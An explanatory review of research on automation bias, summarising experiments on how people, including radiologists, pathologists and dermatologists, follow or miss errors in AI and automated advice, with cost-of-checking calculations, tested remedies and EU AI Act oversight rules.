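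An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows that having other tasks affects how well people notice an automated system's failures. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges. If its reliability stayed constant, they became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. They did better if its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught the failures efficiently in both cases. Most offices resemble the version with several tasks, since people give work to an AI system so they can do something else.

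More pressure does not always reduce checking. Goddard found studies in which heavy workloads increased reliance on the machine, but one in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people looked at the data more closely.

People who look carefully can also go wrong because they start from the machine's answer. In an experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, though everybody could see that the number was irrelevant to the question. A machine's answer is usually informative, which makes it harder to set aside. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* applies the idea to software that estimates how much of an essay an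 AI wrote, by showing teachers a figure of 7 or 87 per cent. A teacher who sees 87 per cent before reading the essay may look for signs of cheating and treat a stiff or unusually polished sentence as proof.

People may feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine. In Skitka's experiment, the students who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also made the most errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the errors, because the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour. Skitka also cites a similar effect with human partners, from an experiment in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did when working alone.

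Finally, people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In a thousand images, that would be 35 missed targets out of 500 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second, where a constant 7 per cent would give fewer than one. This effect doesn't require any trust in a machine, since someone who has correctly reported no target several hundred times has good reason to expect none in the next image.

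These causes can easily affect the same person at once. For example, a manager reading the fortieth accurate AI summary of the week might be busy, have seen the summary before the document, assume that a colleague will read it too, and have found no errors for months.

### How often wrong advice changes a decision

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) is a systematic review of how often the bias occurs and how to reduce it. The reviewers searched several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. Few of the 74 were designed to measure the effect of wrong advice, so the reviewers could pool only four comparable studies with control groups, all from healthcare.

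People who received wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 per cent), compared with 172 of 407 cases (42 per cent) in control groups who worked without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent in relative terms, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 44 per cent. The raw rates differ by about 12 percentage points, so most of the people who agreed with the wrong advice would probably have been wrong without it.

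Counting harmful reversals, where a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after using the system, avoids mixing these groups. In four studies that recorded answers before and after, Goddard found harmful reversals in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. One of the studies found twice as many changes from wrong to right, so the system did more good than harm there. These studies had no control groups, though, and some people would change a right answer to a wrong one just by reconsidering it.

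The review also found experiments with no automation bias. In one, people could easily dismiss the machine's false alarms because they looked unlike the false alarms that people raise themselves. A language model's wrong answers may be harder to dismiss, because they often look like ones a competent person might have written.

Much of this evidence comes from older systems that gave short messages. Fluent prose might worsen automation bias by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) suggests one way it could happen. Okumura gave four current language models business statistics that showed a correlation without establishing a cause. The models warned about this in 92 to 100 per cent of responses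 when the request sounded academic, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when it asked for practical advice. A manager deciding how to act would therefore usually not see the warning. Asking the model to reconsider the causal question restored the warning in most cases, but a user has to suspect a problem before asking.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

If people were good at spotting a machine's errors, a person working with an AI system should outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, to allow comparison between studies that measured accuracy and those that measured errors or quality.

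Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over their own performance, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task:

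| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the machine. If so, that is encouraging for competent users, at least while they remain better than the system. The hotel review results also show that a poor joint result can come from too little trust as well as too much. Participants would have scored 73 per cent if they had accepted all the AI's answers, but they scored 69 because they rejected some good advice.

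*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which it calls a sanity check. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, so old technology is unlikely to explain it.

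These studies measure average performance, which counts a misidentified sparrow and a fatal dose as one error each, so they don't show that the person should step aside whenever the AI is better. Stepping aside may be right for routine work with small stakes. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably stop rare disasters. The experiments on rare events give some reason to doubt that they would.

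### Experts who trust the machine less

People sometimes trust a machine less than they would trust a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better.

A newer experiment, described by Parker (2026) in *Humans Monitoring AI*, found a similar difference among experts. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos had education experts grade student work with the help of recommended grades. They told some experts that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader, but the work and the recommendations were identical. When a recommended grade was harsher than the one an expert would have given, experts raised it more if they believed it came from an AI. The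 experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, was randomised and preregistered, meaning that the team fixed its plan before collecting the data.

Parker reports a "gap" 22 per cent larger under the AI label but defines the gap loosely, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The result rules out the idea that experts simply defer to whatever a computer tells them, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Extra corrections help students whom the AI marked too harshly but also wrongly reward those who deserved low marks. If the label alone changes how much an expert corrects, some of the correction is unrelated to the quality of the advice.

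The grading task also made it easy to disagree. The expert had the whole essay in view, had an opinion about it, and could see that the recommended grade was lower. Skitka's students had to turn away from a demanding task before they could find anything to disagree with. The same expert might overrule an AI's harsh grade but not notice that its summary of the essay had left out a page.

### When a check is worth its cost

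So far, missing an error looks like a weakness of attention or judgement. Sometimes it is the result of a reasonable decision not to look. Checking takes time, so a simple rule is to check when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of checking:

*p* × *r* × *S* > *k*

As before, *p* is the chance of an error and *S* is its severity; *r* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *k* is the cost of the check.

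Suppose that an AI system prepares figures for an accountant whose time costs $60 an hour. Two per cent of the figures are wrong, and each wrong one that gets through costs $1,000. The accountant can do different things depending on what comes with the figure:

| What comes with the figure | Cost of the check | Errors it would reveal | Expected loss avoided | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the accountant recalculates it | $30 | 9 in 10 | $18 | No |
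| The invoices behind it, ready to compare | $5 | 9 in 10 | $18 | Yes |
| A paragraph of general reasoning | $2 | 1 in 20 | $1 | No |

The list of invoices helps because it lets the accountant check the figure well with little effort. The paragraph is quick to read, but a wrong figure can come with equally convincing reasoning. The paragraph may even do harm if the accountant reads it and concludes that the figure is less likely to be wrong and that comparing the invoices is unnecessary.

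Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. The drawn route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where seeing that a line runs through a wall takes much less time than finding a route. It made no clear difference in easy mazes, since people could solve those themselves. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao likewise conclude from the wider research that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

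The rule also explains why a better system may not make its user's clients safer. In 1,000 figures, the accountant's system makes 20 errors, and comparing the invoices catches 18 of them, so two get through. If a new model makes two errors in 1,000, each check prevents an expected loss of only $1.80 but still costs $5. The accountant sensibly stops checking, and two errors still get through. The entire gain from the better model is about $5,000 of saved time. Skipping the checks is worthwhile if every error costs $1,000, but not if an occasional error bankrupts a client.

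The person who decides whether to check also often bears only part of the loss. If the accountant expects to pay for a tenth of each error and the client for the rest, then even with the old model, a $5 check saves the accountant only $1.80. The accountant can skip it without being lazy or confused. More training in the psychology of automation would not change these amounts, but making the accountant liable or the check cheaper would.

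### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making people decide before they see the machine's answer directly targets anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier replacements for ingredients in photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company could require its staff to use such a design, but it would then pay for a human answer every time.

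Explanations have a mixed record, as the cost rule would predict. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggested a reason for the disappointing results. The typical experiment lasted one session, had no practice trials, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

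With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. It is still plausible that feedback helps, since people can hardly learn which explanations accompany wrong answers if they never find out which answers were wrong.

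In real work, people may find out late, or never, that they missed an error. Airport security addresses this problem with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns within seconds whether they caught it. The planted items also make targets less rare and let the airport measure how many its staff miss. Laboratory work supports this approach. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards.

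A company could do the same with AI output by planting errors in the documents its staff review. If the system makes one natural error in every 1,000 items, planting ten more per 1,000 makes errors 11 times as common. The company can also estimate what share of the natural errors its staff catch. If reviewers find 150 of 200 planted errors, the estimate is 75 per cent, plus or minus about six percentage points. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones, which is difficult to arrange because the natural errors that matter most are the ones nobody has found yet. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, and someone has to remove them all before the documents reach customers.

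Baggage screeners look for weapons rather than review a machine's judgement, so the case for seeding AI output with known errors rests more on research into rare targets than on trials with AI.

Skitka's second experiment tested several simpler remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction from the aid had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member, who shared the monitoring while working through multiplication problems. Students taught about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among students taught only that they must verify. But the training did not reduce errors of omission. That fits the attentional account, because a silent failure, unlike a wrong direction, does not prompt a person to remember the lesson.

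Studies conflict on whether holding people responsible reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not it was imposed, checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Goddard's review also found some support for changes to the display, such as showing advice less prominently, updating the displayed confidence level for each case, and describing the situation instead of recommending an action.

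Dividing the work may be better than having a person review all of it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better joint results where people and AI had divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this was an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways.

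Liu and Gao found that language models have a version of the same problem when they check another machine's output. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. A note falsely stating that the code contained a safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The models stopped looking, much as Skitka's students did when their aid was silent. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note separately, before the model judged the code, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount for another.

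### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems be able to remain aware of it. These systems include many used in recruitment, education, credit and medical devices. Providers must also design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

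These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that rank job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

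Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Students whom Skitka's team had trained about the bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directions. The requirements for competence and authority may do more, particularly if an organisation takes "support" to mean enough time to check and a system that makes checking easy.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that a second person may not help much, but those pairs watched the same screen together and could leave the work to each other. Two people who examine the photographs without knowing each other's verdict have less opportunity to do that, though both will still have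 seen the machine's match first.

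## Experiments with physicians

Lawmakers who require human oversight of AI rely on a qualified person to recognise a wrong output. Experiments with physicians test whether people who could do the work without AI recognise its errors, but their decisions in these experiments do not affect real patients.

### Planted errors in scans and case histories

The most alarming figures come from studies of seeded errors, which researchers put into a system's output on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI system. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

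When the AI suggested the right category for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. When it suggested the wrong one, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent, and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can send healthy women for further tests.

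Training in the weaknesses of AI did not prevent such errors in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

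For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered recommendations. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

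Neither experiment included physicians who worked without recommendations, so the gaps combine the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. The studies that Goddard pooled did have unaided control groups, and the rate of wrong decisions was only 12 percentage points higher with wrong advice than with no advice.

In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) both with and without an AI system. On scans where the system had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were so small that a single trusting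 or stubborn reader could have shifted the results. Still, a scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The results for Dratsch's very experienced radiologists suggest, however, that expertise may offer only limited protection.

People may mislead physicians as easily as AI systems do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or from a human expert.

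Missing alerts can cause errors too. In an eye-tracking study described in the same review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the system failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the system and 39 per cent with it. Skitka's students made similar errors of omission when their aid gave no alert. The researchers deliberately chose cases with many system errors, so the difference is weak evidence of how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

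Planted errors have the same limitation. Clinics would soon stop using a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, or in three of six. It is hard to tell whether this makes physicians in the experiments miss a larger or smaller share of errors than they would in practice. Frequent errors should make physicians more careful, so they might miss a larger share if errors were rare. But researchers also choose which cases to add errors to and how, and those errors may be more convincing than the ones a real system makes.

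### CORA and its citations

Other researchers study the errors a system makes on its own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. A language model answers from the passages CORA finds, which are shown as citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer. Across all 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

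An average like this combines two abilities, which Chanda and colleagues measured separately. Adoption ("relative AI reliance" in the paper) is how often physicians who were initially wrong switched to the system's right answer. Resistance ("relative self-reliance") is how often physicians who were initially right kept their answer when the system gave a wrong one. A physician who accepted every suggestion would score 100 per cent for adoption and zero for resistance, while one who ignored every suggestion would score the opposite. A physician who could always tell right suggestions from wrong ones would score 100 per cent on both.

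The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Adoption was 110 out of 171 (64.3 per cent), and resistance was 31 out of 48 (64.6 per cent). The physicians rejected some of what CORA told them, but they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it.

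Those 17 were among 23 harmful reversals in the whole study. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had also given, so a wrong suggestion can't explain the change. Reconsidering may also have corrected some wrong answers. Every physician saw CORA's answer after working alone, so the study can't separate CORA's help from the benefit of a second look. However, none of the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong ended with the right answer, which suggests that a second look alone corrected few errors.

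Physicians' resistance to CORA's wrong answers varied greatly with how they judged its citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) when at least one seemed to. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer more often if a source seemed to support it (93 of 121 cases, or 77 per cent) than if none did (17 of 50, or 34 per cent).

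A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it discusses the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the fact that decides the question. A physician who finds the expected terms in it may think the check is complete. This kind of error is harder to catch than the invented court case, which a lawyer can expose by looking it up, because the passage is real and relevant.

Trusting the citations was still reasonable. CORA's answer was right 93 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question found a supportive source, and 66 per cent of the time otherwise. A physician who relied on the citations would usually do well, but would be least likely to catch the few wrong answers with a convincing source.

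The drop from 92 to 35 per cent does not prove that the citations made physicians switch. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and although they were told to judge the sources separately, those already inclined to switch may have read them more generously. The two groups are also small. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing both right and wrong answers with supportive sources, sources that are relevant but not supportive, and no sources, which would show how much of the effect the citations cause.

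### Two studies of tissue samples

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the share is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an estimate from a real AI system that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing.

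The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the system than without it. But in about 7 per cent of the 560 assisted assessments (a little under 40), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the system. That rate is within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that Goddard found in older studies. The system may not have caused all of these reversals, since a person who estimates 24 per cent one day could easily estimate 27 per cent two weeks later.

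Half of the images came with a time limit. The limit did not make reversals more common, but when they occurred, the experts' answers were further from the truth. On average, the system's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The size of the error matters because if a pathologist greatly overestimates the share of tumour cells, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample, find no mutation, and give the treating physician false confidence in a negative result.

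Harmful reversals were much rarer in a larger trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that interprets slides of lung tissue. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*) had eight pathologists each assess 658 cases twice, once with the model and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. In the 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 diagnoses (9.1 per cent) were wrong without the model and right with it. Only 32 (0.6 per cent) were right without the model and wrong with it, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction from the model in just 12 of those.

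This evidence does not show that lung pathologists handle AI advice far better than dermatologists or radiologists do, because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. In 93 of those 120 (77.5 per cent), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction.

### Harm per wrong suggestion and harm per case

The same trial can therefore yield a figure of 0.6 per cent or 77.5 per cent, and both are correct. The first is a share of all cases, and the second is a share of only those in which the model was wrong. The second also includes 81 readings in which the pathologist also made the wrong diagnosis without the model. Excluding these leaves 12 readings, or 10 per cent of the wrong suggestions, in which a pathologist who was right without the model adopted its wrong answer.

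CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician had been right in 48 of them and wrong in the other 44.

| | CORA | PulmoFoundation |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted decisions | 736 | 5,264 |
| Wrong suggestions | 92 (12.5%) | 120 (2.3%) |
| Right answers lost to a wrong suggestion | 17 | 12 |
| **Harm per wrong suggestion** | **18.5%** | **10%** |
| **Harm per case** | **2.3%** | **0.2%** |
| Wrong answers corrected | 110 (14.9%) | 477 (9.1%) |

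Harm per wrong suggestion was less than twice as high with CORA, but harm per case was about ten times as high. Most of the difference comes from how often the systems were wrong. Harm per case is the product of three shares:

share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those in which the physician would have been right alone × share of those in which the physician gives way

For CORA, this is 92/736 × 48/92 × 17/48 = 17/736. The last factor is what most people mean by automation bias, and it may have been similar in the two studies. It was 35 per cent for CORA. With PulmoFoundation, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings in which the model was wrong. If they would also have been right without the model in all 26, they abandoned a correct diagnosis in 12 of 38 cases, or 32 per cent. If they would have been wrong without it in some of the 26, the share is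 higher.

The middle factor shows that the cases an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too, a weakness of human review that has little to do with deference. Physicians answering alone were wrong in 27 per cent of the decisions that CORA got right and 48 per cent of those it got wrong. In the lung trial, pathologists without the model were wrong about 17 per cent of the time overall, but at least 68 per cent of the time on the cases the model got wrong. Physicians' final answers were right for 34 per cent of CORA's errors and 22 per cent of PulmoFoundation's. These are estimates of *d*, the share of errors that the user catches, and they are far below what the physicians' general accuracy would suggest.

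A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to weigh the harm per case against the cases in which the system helps. Both systems did well on this comparison. With CORA, physicians corrected more than six answers for every right answer they lost to a wrong suggestion, and with PulmoFoundation they corrected about 40. But the harm per case stays the same only while the system's error rate does, and a software update or a different group of patients can change that rate. For example, when Guo and colleagues ran PulmoFoundation on 386 consecutive surgical patients, it misjudged whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes in 103 of them. The trial with pathologists did not include that task.

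If the model's error rate on the trial's tasks rose from 2.3 to 25 per cent, and one wrong suggestion in ten still led a pathologist to abandon a right answer, harm per case would rise from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent. It would probably rise further, because many of the new errors would be on easier cases, which more pathologists would have got right alone. Harm per wrong suggestion is therefore a better guide than harm per case to periods when the model makes more errors than usual. It is also more useful for assessing an attacker who can alter the suggestions, because the attacker decides how many are wrong.

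Neither figure applies exactly to new conditions, because physicians may check more carefully after a run of errors and less carefully after months without any.

### Explanations, warnings and feedback

Researchers have tried to make wrong AI suggestions easier for physicians to recognise. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for this purpose with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any errors, in one of three formats.

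| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The results give only limited support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in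 which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were the most likely to give GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong. This is surprising, because physicians learn to consider several possibilities so that they don't settle on one too soon. The list may have made the radiologists feel that someone had already considered the alternatives. However, the comparison depends on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. Some of the radiologists who repeated GPT-4's mistake would also have made it alone.

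*AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Warning physicians about a particular answer has produced better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an estimate of the recommendation's accuracy, shown as a score and a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

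The traffic light reflected the average rating of three language models from different families. Such models should be good at spotting an error that a researcher inserted into an otherwise sound answer. They may do worse on natural errors, because different models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. If all the models share a wrong answer, a green light could have the same effect as CORA's convincing citations. The trial didn't test this.

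Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would discover a faulty AI system by watching what happened to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the patients' actual sensitivity. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

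In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients with that label and 56 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the labelled patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer for both was 50. The mistaken label therefore kept the drug from many patients who would have benefited from it.

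In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients with the favourable label and 37 per cent of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. The labels account for the difference between the two ratings, but they probably do not fully explain why the physicians thought the drug worked, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway.

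Part of the problem is that physicians who believed a label collected poor evidence about it. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A physician who cares about patients would be unlikely to withhold a promising drug just to test a label. The task was artificial, though, because participants had no medical knowledge to draw on and did not know whether anyone had validated the system, so trusting it at first was reasonable. Keeping that trust through 60 results is harder to defend, but Vinas and colleagues point out that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

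### Whether the help outweighs the harm

CORA and PulmoFoundation made physicians more accurate on average, but access to a good system does not guarantee an improvement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work on up to six difficult cases with their usual reference tools, or with those tools and GPT-4. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

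The physicians gained little from the model, even though it performed better than they did and no one had planted errors. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and a similar scoring scheme, but instructed GPT-4 to produce its own analysis, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise both. Some of the 70 physicians saw the model's analysis before answering, and others saw it afterwards. The average score was 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the model gave a second opinion, and 85 per cent when it went first. The model alone scored about as well as either group did with its help.

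Among physicians who received a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. The rises were also larger, totalling 102 points, while 11 of the 12 falls were of one point and the other was of two. The conventional score came from the same physicians' first answers, so some of the improvement may be due to taking a second look. A second look can't explain the result for physicians who saw the model's analysis first.

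These physicians also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This complicates the advice to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. If a system is usually right, its influence improves average performance. Deciding first should help mainly when the system is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not design their trial to measure those cases separately.

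A second opinion from the model may be less independent than it looks. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the model had. The model apparently anchored on what the physician had written.

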